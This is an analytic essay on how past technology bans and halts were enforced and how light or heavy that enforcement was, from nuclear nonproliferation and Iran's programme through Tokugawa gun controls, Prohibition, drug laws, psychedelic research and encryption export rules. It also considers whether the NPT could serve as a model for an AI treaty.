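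India exposed the gap in the controls in 1974, when it tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to be very cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992, after inspectors had seen what Iraq had bought from Western firms, the group extended its controls to ordinary industrial goods that also have nuclear uses, such as certain machine tools. Companies need a licence to export these goods and risk prosecution if they ship them without one.

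The best-known evader was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who took centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American and British intelligence had broken up most of his network by early 2004. By then Pakistan had tested several bombs. The controls had delayed its programme and made it more expensive but had not stopped it.

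### Programmes that ended without an attack

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly asked for them. The country had uranium, reactors and good engineers. It also had a motive, because it was neutral and close to the Soviet Union. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's federation strongly opposed the weapons. The armed forces also realised that a bomb would take money from their aircraft and ships. The government kept postponing the decision and signed the NPT in 1968.

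No one threatened to bomb Sweden or ruin its economy. The United States sold it cheap reactor fuel on condition that it used the fuel peacefully, and Swedish officers privately expected American help in a war. Sweden is a good counterexample to the strategic claim about technologies that offer a large military advantage. Its leaders had the means to build a bomb and a serious reason to want one, and they decided against it after years of public debate. A critic could fairly reply that Sweden chose to rely on American nuclear weapons instead.

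American pressure was much blunter in South Korea. After the United States withdrew 20,000 of its troops, President Park Chung-hee started a weapons programme in the early 1970s and agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned him that he was risking the alliance and the loans he needed for a power reactor. He cancelled the purchase in 1976.

Taiwan gave way to similar pressure in the late 1970s but later resumed some of the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and CIA informant, fled to the United States. The US government then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied plutonium for weapons.

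South Korea under Park and Taiwan were both dictatorships when they began these programmes, and the coercion fell on a few leaders and scientists. Ordinary South Koreans and Taiwanese lost nothing they would have noticed. But the threat worked because both governments depended on American protection, which very few countries can offer or withdraw.

South Africa got furthest, building six bombs before giving them up. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled soon after he took office in 1989. The country joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted other countries to lift the sanctions they had imposed over apartheid. His government may also have been reluctant to leave the weapons to a Black majority government. Inspectors checked the production records to confirm that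 no material was missing.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples indicated that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspections had worked, but no government knew how to make North Korea comply. In 1994 the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon. American commanders thought a strike could start a war with hundreds of thousands of casualties, since North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

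The two governments made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production, with inspectors monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. The United States delivered oil late, and the reactors fell far behind schedule, while North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from Khan. The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested its first bomb in 2006. It now has perhaps 50 warheads.

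The Security Council responded with sanctions that by 2017 covered most of North Korea's exports and limited its oil imports, but they have not made its leaders give up any weapons. Kim Jong Un faces no elections and can make his people bear the hardship. He has also seen what happened to Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 and was killed in 2011 by rebels with NATO air support.

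Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that cases like this make sanctions look less effective than they are. Governments that rely on the United States tend to give in when they expect sanctions, so the sanctions are never imposed. Sanctions mostly fall on governments with little to lose from them. This explains why South Korea gave in to a threat in 1976, while North Korea hasn't given in after decades of sanctions.

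North Korea is the best evidence for the strategic claim. Everything short of war failed to stop its determined government from getting nuclear weapons, and war would have done too much harm. But its neighbours South Korea and Japan, which could both build them fairly quickly, still have none twenty years after the first North Korean test.

### Iraq and the effects of bombing

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

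Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, argues that the 1981 raid replaced a fairly remote danger of an Iraqi bomb with a greater one, although many people remember it as having kept the bomb from Saddam Hussein. Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work lacked direction, and the French engineers and IAEA inspectors at Osirak would have made it difficult to produce plutonium there. Afterwards, Saddam ordered a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium. It grew from a few hundred people to several thousand, and by 1991 it might have been a few years from a bomb.

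Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway and that losing the reactor pushed him towards slower methods. They point out that he still had no weapon ten years later. Neither they nor Braut-Hegghammer can show how quickly he would have moved without the raid, but her evidence of how little the programme had achieved before 1981 makes the usual story hard to believe.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme because planners did not know where it was. UN inspectors found most of it after the war and destroyed it. Iraq never restarted the programme, but it had lied so often that few governments trusted its denials. In March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and Britain invaded that month to enforce a halt that was already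 in place, and their own investigators later confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991. More than 100,000 civilians died violently in the war and the years of fighting that followed.

Syria is a better case for bombing. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Syria had no spare equipment or large group of experts, and it did not rebuild. Seven years later Islamic State controlled the area.

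In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War. They found that some had delayed a programme, mainly by destroying plants that were hard to replace. That fits the difference between the Syrian and Iraqi reactors, because Syria's whole effort seems to have depended on one building, while Iraq had scientists, money and another way to make bomb material.

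### Iran

Iran's case is the longest, and its government has faced many kinds of pressure. The Associated Press' *US–Iran nuclear timeline* dates the dispute to August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group and Western intelligence services exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment the next year and announced in 2006 that it would resume.

Around 2009 someone, almost certainly the United States and Israel, infected the computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant with Stuxnet, a program that made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and was soon making more enriched uranium than before. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and from 2012 American and European sanctions roughly halved Iran's oil exports.

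In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. It put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and accepted very close inspection. The United States estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The limits were due to expire in stages over 10 to 15 years, which was the critics' main complaint.

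President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, and another attack hit the site on 11 April 2021. Five days after that, Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Iranian officials said this was a response to the sabotage, but they may have wanted to do it anyway, as leverage in talks that had started that month.

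Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, in a twelve-day war that destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had just declared another plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

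Estimates of the delay differ widely:

- Trump claimed the sites were "totally destroyed", as Fortune (2025) reported, while an early American intelligence assessment put the setback at a few months.
- American agencies had thought before the war that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. They later raised this to between nine months and a year, according to Stezhensky, in *U.S. strikes leave Iran’s nuclear timeline largely intact, intelligence finds*.
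- Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, an Israeli analysis written after a second round of attacks, puts the delay at three to five years.

Some of this disagreement is about whether to measure the time a government would need to make one crude bomb or the time it would need to rebuild its nuclear industry. A government that kept its uranium and a few hidden centrifuges could make the bomb long before it could rebuild the industry.

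The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports that two months of war did not change the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, mainly because the attacks concentrated on conventional military targets.

The new leader is Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, drawing on the New York Times, reported in July that American agencies think he wants a bomb more than his father did and that the killing strengthened Iran's nuclear ambitions. But much of their information about his views dates from before the war, so the attacks cannot explain all of the difference. The agencies had seen no attempt to restart enrichment, but Iran had moved centrifuges into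 a deep site called Pickaxe Mountain.

Supporters of force can point out that Iran has not built a bomb, though it could have done so for more than twenty years. But the strikes also deprived other governments of most of their knowledge of the programme. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent since June 2025. The agency is supposed to check it every month under its guidelines. Further enrichment could turn this stockpile into material for as many as ten bombs. Since the first war, inspectors have visited only one Iranian site, the power station at Bushehr, most recently in September 2026.

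Experts believe most of the uranium survived, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) notes that the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which workers could move without heavy equipment. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening.

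Iran told the IAEA in November that it would not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). An inspector's report would show an attacker where to aim, so a government that expects more bombing has a real reason to keep inspectors out. Iran also has obvious reasons to hide the uranium, however, and its complaint may be an excuse.

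A memorandum in June 2026 was meant to lead to a final agreement on nuclear limits and sanctions within 60 days. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in early December that talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the American navy was blockading Iranian ports.

The 2015 agreement with Iran and the 2025 strikes gained similar amounts of time by official American estimates, though the estimates measure slightly different things. The agreement did this without killing anyone, and it let inspectors see what Iran was doing. But it depended on Iran and the United States keeping their word for over a decade, and the United States left after three years.

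### The cost to ordinary people

Inspections and supplier controls mostly burden governments and specialised companies. Sanctions and wars have hurt far more people, most of whom had no say in whether their government sought nuclear weapons.

The sanctions on Iraq were the most sweeping. The Security Council imposed them in August 1990 because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and kept them after the Gulf War until Iraq could prove it had disarmed. They stopped nearly all legal oil sales for six years, and most Iraqis came to depend on government rations. Campaigners often said the sanctions had killed half a million children. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed in 2017 that this figure rested on a survey the Iraqi government had manipulated, and later surveys found no such rise in child deaths. The poverty was real, however. Iraqis could not vote out Saddam or the Security Council, and either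 the United States or Britain could veto lifting the sanctions. Because the sanctions severely punished a whole population that had no way to object, they come close to authoritarian enforcement without a world government.

Iranians have also suffered from sanctions. Medicine was formally exempt, but patients still ran short of some drugs because foreign banks were afraid to handle Iranian payments.

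War has been much worse. Human Rights Activists in Iran, a monitoring group based in the United States, had documented the deaths of 1,701 Iranian civilians in the 2026 war by 7 April, including at least 254 children. On the first day, an American missile strike on a primary school in the southern town of Minab killed 156 people, 120 of them pupils. Stopping an Iranian bomb was one of Trump's main stated reasons for starting the war, though the United States and Israel had several other aims, so not all of these deaths can be attributed to enforcing a halt.

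### The treaty as a model for AI

Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is among the writers who want an AI treaty modelled on the NPT. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in August 2026 by the conservative news site the Washington Free Beacon, argues that the NPT did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. There were five recognised nuclear states when countries ratified it, and four more have acquired the bomb since. On this view, American power was the main limit on the spread, because allies held back when they expected the United States to defend them. South Koreans increasingly want their own bomb, on the same view, because they are less sure that it would.

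The article argues that Washington probably could not offer a comparable guarantee for AI. Cyberattacks are already constant, so no sensible leader would give up the best defensive tools on a promise that someone else would punish attackers. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used a model with freely downloadable weights against Taiwanese government websites, and that no treaty can recall such a model.

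The article is right that protection matters, as South Korea and Taiwan showed in the 1970s. Its count of nuclear states is much weaker evidence, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had its first weapon before the treaty existed. Of the more than 180 countries that joined as non-nuclear states, only North Korea has since built a bomb. The article also describes the treaty as a way to share information about peaceful nuclear power, but leaves out its inspections. Inspections support allies' guarantees of protection, because South Korea can more easily rely on an ally while inspectors can confirm that Japan is not building a bomb.

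Its point about hacking models is a good objection to a treaty meant to withdraw existing AI tools. It is a weaker objection to a limit on training more powerful ones, because governments could keep the defences they already have.

A more serious problem with the NPT as a model is that it let the leading powers keep their weapons and build more. A slowdown of frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China first, but an exact copy of the NPT would restrict countries such as Brazil and leave the biggest developers alone. Closer precedents are the nuclear test bans and the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each side watched the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian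 missile that broke the limits.

Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make AI competition stable and what they would gain from holding back. The superpowers reached that point on nuclear weapons only after both had large arsenals. By the time the major powers reach it on AI, they may already have built the systems a treaty was supposed to prevent.

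Other countries would also need a reason to join. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also describes, adapts the NPT's bargain. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. Access to chips and AI's benefits might satisfy countries that have little chance of building frontier AI themselves, but it would do less for a country that fears an attack than the protection the United States offered its allies. Like the NPT, the arrangement could also look like a club of rich states guarding their lead. Some AI treaty drafts allow force against violators, but the history of Iraq and Iran suggests that this could lead countries to continue the work in secret.

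Vermeer thinks nuclear-style governance could suit AI, provided that the AI threatens serious and widespread harm, takes great resources to build and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor and control. Uranium meets the last condition well, but inspectors who had known the size of Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram lost track of it once the bombing started.

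## Bans that had to reach ordinary people

A village blacksmith could make a musket, and almost anyone can ferment fruit juice or copy a computer program, whereas enriching uranium takes a government or a very large company. A government that bans something ordinary people can do has to enforce the ban on thousands or millions of them. If halting a technology ever requires a police state, it should be in cases like these.

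### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's warlords adopted guns quickly. Portuguese travellers brought matchlock muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and within two years Japanese smiths were copying them. By the 1590s about 30 percent of Japan's troops carried guns. The civil wars ended soon after 1600 with the victory of the Tokugawa family, whose shoguns (military rulers) governed from Edo, now Tokyo, until 1867.

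Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, gave a famous account of what happened next in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. According to a summary by Kirkus Reviews, the Japanese gave up guns after 1637 and did without them for over 200 years. Perrin hoped the story would encourage people who were trying to control nuclear weapons. David Kopel, an American gun-rights advocate, later concluded from it that Japan could get rid of its guns only because it was an isolated island under a totalitarian dictatorship.

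Historians of Japan reject this story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) reviews their research and finds that people of every class went on owning guns. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled before the Tokugawa, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns, but he mainly targeted swords, and his main purpose was to set warriors apart from everyone else. In 1687 farmers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the lord's warriors had 200. The 955 households in the mountain villages of Shiiba had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Estimates for the whole country range from 150,000 to 200,000 guns.

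Most village guns were for scaring or killing the boar and deer that ate crops. Howell (2009) argues in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that people thought of these guns as farm tools for much of the Tokugawa period. Warriors also kept their guns, and Galindo García (2026) describes in *Tools and regalia* how guns became marks of rank as well as tools.

The shogunate did impose controls. From 1607 it tried to confine gunmaking to authorised smiths, and forbade them to travel to other provinces or share their methods. It also paid some of them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they wouldn't need to sell guns illegally. Smiths in Sakai, a port near Osaka, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by 1700, though peace would have reduced demand anyway. Farmers needed a gun licence, and their own villages did most of the checking. One village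 refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted more.

Villagers still hid guns. When inspectors went looking for unregistered ones in the 1830s, they promised not to punish owners who came forward. Officials in Sanbagawa, a village north-west of Edo, counted 94 guns in 1839, then found six more in a recount.

The Tokugawa shogunate was authoritarian. It made the regional lords leave their wives and heirs in Edo, in effect as hostages. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. But the shogunate used these powers mainly to suppress violence, and cared much less about who owned weapons. After a farmers' uprising in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels. The government replaced him, and the new lord gave the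 guns back. In later protests farmers fired guns as signals but hardly ever at people, and lords rarely fired on farmers. Enomoto describes this as an informal agreement that both sides had reason to keep.

The shogunate wanted peace and got more than two centuries with very little war. Gunmaking also stagnated. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a more convenient musket, by 1643 but never adopted it widely. Nobody urgently needed a better gun because Japan had no foreign enemy and no civil war. When Western warships began to threaten the country in the nineteenth century, its lords rearmed. Kopel was right that the regime was harsh, but it did not rid the country of guns.

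Japan came much closer to giving up guns in 1945, under American military occupation. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected about 384,000 hunting guns, 396,000 other rifles and 900,000 Japanese swords. Police inspected homes, sometimes with foreign troops, and spread rumours that anyone caught with a weapon would face a court martial. The Japanese could not vote the occupiers out, so this was close to authoritarian enforcement. Yet Japan's elected governments kept the ban after independence in 1952 and replaced it with a similar law in 1958.

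### Alcohol in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933 the United States banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks. The ban was a constitutional amendment that 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Prohibition in the Federal Courts*, the government had never tried so hard to regulate people's daily habits. But drinking itself was not a federal crime, people could keep the alcohol they already had at home, and doctors could prescribe a pint of spirits every ten days.

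The federal Prohibition force was very small for its job. The Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover appointed in 1929 to study law enforcement, counted 1,512 enforcement staff in 1920 and 2,836 in 1930, when the country had about 123 million people. The staff also had to help the Customs Service and the Coast Guard watch nearly 19,000 miles of border and coastline. Almost 40 percent of them left each year on average. When the service began requiring a civil service examination in 1927, 59 percent of those who took it failed. By mid-1930 the service had dismissed 1,604 people for bribery, extortion, theft and similar offences, about one in eleven of everyone it had appointed.

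The agents who stayed were not always useful. In a passage that the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy reproduces, the commission complained of unwarranted searches and of agents who cared more about the number of arrests than about important cases.

Even this small force produced more cases than the courts could handle. New federal criminal cases averaged 75,400 a year from 1921 to 1933, more than four times the level before the First World War. Nearly two-thirds were for alcohol. Federal alcohol convictions rose from about 23,000 in 1922 to more than 40,000 in 1929, according to Justice Department figures in *Prohibition Cases*, a report in a Utah newspaper. State and local courts convicted many more people. To get through the backlog, prosecutors accepted guilty pleas in return for small fines or short sentences, which hardly deterred anyone.

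Congress responded in 1929 by raising the maximum penalty for a first offence to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Judges applied the new law so strictly that even some supporters of Prohibition objected, and in 1931 Congress reduced the penalties for minor offences. The number of federal prisoners still rose from 3,720 in 1920 to 13,352 in 1933, largely because of Prohibition.

The worst penalty under Prohibition was unofficial. The government required manufacturers to poison industrial alcohol to make it undrinkable, and in 1927 it ordered a stronger formula even though officials knew that bootleggers were reselling the alcohol. By some estimates, thousands of people died from drinking it.

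Prohibition also gave the police powers they might not otherwise have gained. In 1925 the Supreme Court let officers search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it held alcohol, and police still rely on that rule. In 1928 the court let them tap telephones without a warrant. Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, after Prohibition had ended. The court sometimes ruled for defendants, as in 1927, when it struck down an Ohio law under which village judges kept a share of the fines they imposed.

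Nobody has reliable figures for how much Americans drank during Prohibition, because illegal sales went unrecorded. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that it fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years. Consumption was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, which suggests that by then the law was no longer reducing it much.

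The Wickersham Commission saw the same pattern at the time. It reported that drinking had increased steadily after the first few years of Prohibition, though it was still below the level before the ban, and that wealthy and professional people were breaking the law quite openly.

Later estimates of the law's own effect are smaller. Wartime limits on brewing and distilling, and state bans, had already reduced drinking before 1920. Dills and Miron find that constitutional prohibition cut cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, by about 10 to 20 percent. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban might have increased drinking slightly. One of his explanations is that bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations, so their prices may not have been much higher than legal prices. These estimates differ, but in all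 of them people kept drinking.

Voters eventually ended Prohibition. Franklin Roosevelt ran for president in 1932 on a promise of repeal. In February 1933 the Senate voted for repeal by 63 to 23 and the House by 289 to 121, and the states had ratified it by December. Repeal needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, just as the ban had, so a determined minority could have blocked it. Prohibition had wide reach and sometimes severe penalties, but its enforcers were accountable throughout, so its enforcement was not fully authoritarian.

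The case is still consistent with the claim that a halt needs a police state. A democracy passed the law, failed to enforce it and gave up, as someone who believes the claim would expect.

### Illegal drugs

Governments have kept bans on other drugs for much longer. Nearly every country has joined the United Nations drug treaties of 1961 and 1971, which commit members to restrict drugs such as heroin, cocaine and LSD to medical and scientific use. Roughly 300 million people still take a controlled drug each year.

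American police made more than a million drug arrests in most years from the 1990s to the 2010s, the majority for possession. The number of people in prisons and jails for drug offences rose from about 40,000 in 1980 to more than 400,000 in the 2010s. Black Americans were much more likely than white Americans to be held for these offences, although surveys found that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

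Cocaine and heroin both became much cheaper on American streets between the early 1980s and the 2000s, even as the prisons filled. Prices should have risen if enforcement had made the drugs scarce, but imprisoned dealers were easy to replace. Prohibition probably still has some effect, since both drugs cost far more than they would if companies could sell them legally, and far fewer people use them than drink or smoke. Some of the harm to users and their neighbours comes from the drugs themselves and would continue under legalisation.

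American voters have been able to change drug laws, slowly. Colorado and Washington legalised recreational cannabis by referendum in 2012, and about half the states have now legalised it, although federal law still restricts it. Oregon's voters decriminalised possession of small amounts of all drugs in 2020. After public drug use became a political issue there, the state legislature made possession a crime again in 2024.

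But an elected government can also enforce a ban violently. Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in 2016 after promising to kill drug dealers. By the government's own count, police killed more than 6,000 suspects in his anti-drug operations, and human rights groups put the total far higher. He remained popular for most of his term. In 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested him and sent him to the International Criminal Court.

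A few authoritarian governments have come close to ending a drug trade. China had millions of opium users when the Communists took power in 1949. In a 1952 campaign, they arrested about 80,000 people and executed more than 800, while neighbourhood committees and relatives pressed users to stop. Land reform also moved farmers from poppies to food crops. Opium almost disappeared from China for about thirty years. In Afghanistan, the Taliban banned poppy growing in April 2022, and the area under poppies fell by about 95 percent the next year. Farmers lost around $1 billion in income and could do very little about it.

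These are the best cases for the claim that a ban on something ordinary people can make requires authoritarian enforcement, but they don't show that such enforcement is enough. Iran has executed thousands of people for drug offences and still has one of the highest rates of opiate use in the world. Afghan poppies are also unusually easy to police, because they take months to grow and the fields show up on satellite images.

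### Psychedelic research

The same drug laws also stopped a field of science, with hardly any policing. In the 1950s and early 1960s psychiatrists gave LSD to tens of thousands of patients, mostly to treat alcoholism, anxiety and depression. Then recreational use spread, and in the mid-1960s Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, stopped supplying it to researchers. In 1970 Congress put LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, in Schedule I, the most restricted category, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

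Scheduling still allowed research if a scientist obtained a special licence, stored the drug in a safe and got approval for each study from several agencies. But funders lost interest, universities worried about their reputations, and careers in the field began to look hopeless. By the late 1970s almost nobody in the United States was giving psychedelics to human subjects. New studies began only in 1990, when the psychiatrist Rick Strassman started testing a related drug, DMT, in New Mexico after about two years of applications.

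People outside laboratories kept taking LSD. In 1996, nearly 9 percent of American high school seniors told a national survey that they had used it in the past year. So the law almost completely stopped a few hundred scientists, who had licences and salaries to lose, without agents having to raid any universities, but millions of other people ignored it.

The gap in research had other causes besides scheduling. Sandoz's patents had expired, so no company stood to make much money from LSD, and many of the early trials had been poorly designed. In 1962, regulators had also tightened the rules for testing all new drugs. But the renewed interest since the 1990s suggests that some scientists would have continued if the law had made it easier. If psychedelics turn out to be good treatments for depression, the delay seriously harmed patients, even though hardly anyone went to prison over it.

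The illegal trade also had a chokepoint, because making LSD takes a skilled chemist and ingredients that are hard to get, and a single laboratory can supply millions of doses. In November 2000, federal agents arrested two men who were moving an LSD laboratory in Kansas. The share of high school seniors who had used the drug in the past year fell from 6.6 percent in 2000 to 1.9 percent in 2003. Use had been declining since 1996, so the arrests cannot explain the whole fall, but they probably did more to reduce use than thousands of arrests of users did.

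### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s, the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but anyone exporting encryption software needed a licence from the State Department. Exporting it without one could mean up to ten years in prison. The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications and wanted to keep being able to read them.

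In practice, companies could usually export only software with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a spy agency to try one by one, and each extra bit doubles the work. By 1995 a French researcher could do it too, breaking a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days on computers that would otherwise have been idle.

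By then a free program had got around the controls. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, worried that a bill in Congress would give the government access to everyone's encrypted messages. In June 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone with a home computer encrypt email strongly. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and people in other countries had copies within days. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years over whether this counted as illegal export. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging him.

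The export rules also did not cover printed books. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook that contained encryption code but refused to let him export the same code on a floppy disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers later bought printed copies of a newer version, took them to Europe, scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program there.

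As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. His lawyers argued that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas, and that the government may not normally make people ask permission before they speak. A federal judge agreed in 1996. Meanwhile, the government moved most encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's export controls, but it still required licences.

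An appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999, then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the best-known victory for the idea that code is speech never became binding precedent. In 2000, a different appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects source code, but added that the government could still regulate it for a good enough reason.

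The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies sell strong encryption to customers in most countries after a single government review, and let anyone post source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits were only part of the reason for the change. American software companies had complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors, and more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. It had also become hard to argue that 56-bit keys, then the government's standard for ordinary data, were strong enough for businesses. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that cracked one in under three days.

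The controls had worked quite well on large companies, which had too much to lose by smuggling code. Many sold weak encryption abroad throughout the 1990s, and some sold it at home too because one version was simpler to support. The damage was still present in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could make many websites use the old export keys.

The controls failed against people who wanted to give code away. A smuggler of guns or whisky has to get each new shipment past the police, but once PGP was abroad, its users could make unlimited free copies. The government could realistically have stopped it only by blocking its first publication, the kind of restriction American courts are most reluctant to allow. Partly for this reason, Vermeer considers nonphysical assets far harder to govern than physical ones and advises caution about applying the encryption model to AI. Governments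 trying to recall downloadable AI models or limit the publication of AI research would face the same difficulties.

A government without such courts could have jailed Zimmermann, but it could not have recalled the copies of PGP. Even successful secrecy may only delay a technology. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main idea behind PGP by 1973 and told nobody outside the intelligence services. American academics rediscovered it within a few years and published it.

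### Willing buyers and hidden suppliers

Unlike most robbery victims, people who buy or sell illegal whisky or heroin don't want to call the police. To find these sales, police have to search cars, tap telephones and pay informants. As a result, bans on popular goods tend to widen the reach of enforcement even in democracies, and much of the trade continues anyway. Free software is even harder to police because there may be no sale to find.

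Established organisations were much easier to control. When Prohibition began, most American breweries closed or switched to products such as soft drinks and malt syrup. Sandoz stopped supplying LSD, Netscape shipped a browser with weak encryption, and Japan's authorised gunsmiths mostly waited for official orders. All of them had premises that officials could visit and a business or a stipend to lose. Buyers then turned to suppliers who were harder to find, including bootleggers, underground chemists and the makers of Japan's hidden guns.

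Enforcement was still useful despite the evasion, as it was with smuggled CFCs. If Prohibition reduced drinking by a third, it spared some people cirrhosis even though it failed as a ban. But stopping most of the people who wanted to export PGP would have achieved almost nothing, because people abroad could duplicate a single exported copy.

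## What made enforcement light or heavy

Some halts needed little more than a letter from scientists, while others led to sanctions and war. The table rates the main cases, ordered roughly from lightest to heaviest enforcement. The ratings are rough judgements of what enforcers usually did, so a long prison sentence that the law allowed but no court imposed does not count as severe. Reach is narrow if it covers at most a few thousand people or organisations, and wide if it covers millions. Severity is low for lost money, licences or reputation, medium for some prison terms or strong pressure on a government, and high for mass imprisonment, sweeping sanctions or killing. Accountability is high if courts, voters or treaty members could realistically reverse the enforcement.

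| Halt | Reach | Severity | Accountability | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria | Narrow | Low | Medium | Since 2024 | Untested, as nobody can make them yet |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Narrow | Low | High | 1974–76 | Held until safety rules were ready |
| US gain-of-function funding limits | Narrow | Low | Medium | 2014–17, since 2025 | Mostly held, but private work is exempt |
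| Austrian nuclear power | Narrow | Low | High | Since 1978 | Held |
| German nuclear phase-out | Narrow | Low | High | Since 2011 | Held |
| New American reactors | Narrow | Low | High | 1978–2012 | No permits, but little demand |
| Supersonic flight over the US | Narrow | Low | High | About 50 years | Held, but little demand |
| New GM crops in the EU | Narrow | Low | Medium | 1998–2004 | Held |
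| Human cloning | Narrow | Low | High | Since about 1997 | No proven breach, but little demand |
| US psychedelic research | Narrow | Low | High | 1970–90 | Nearly stopped |
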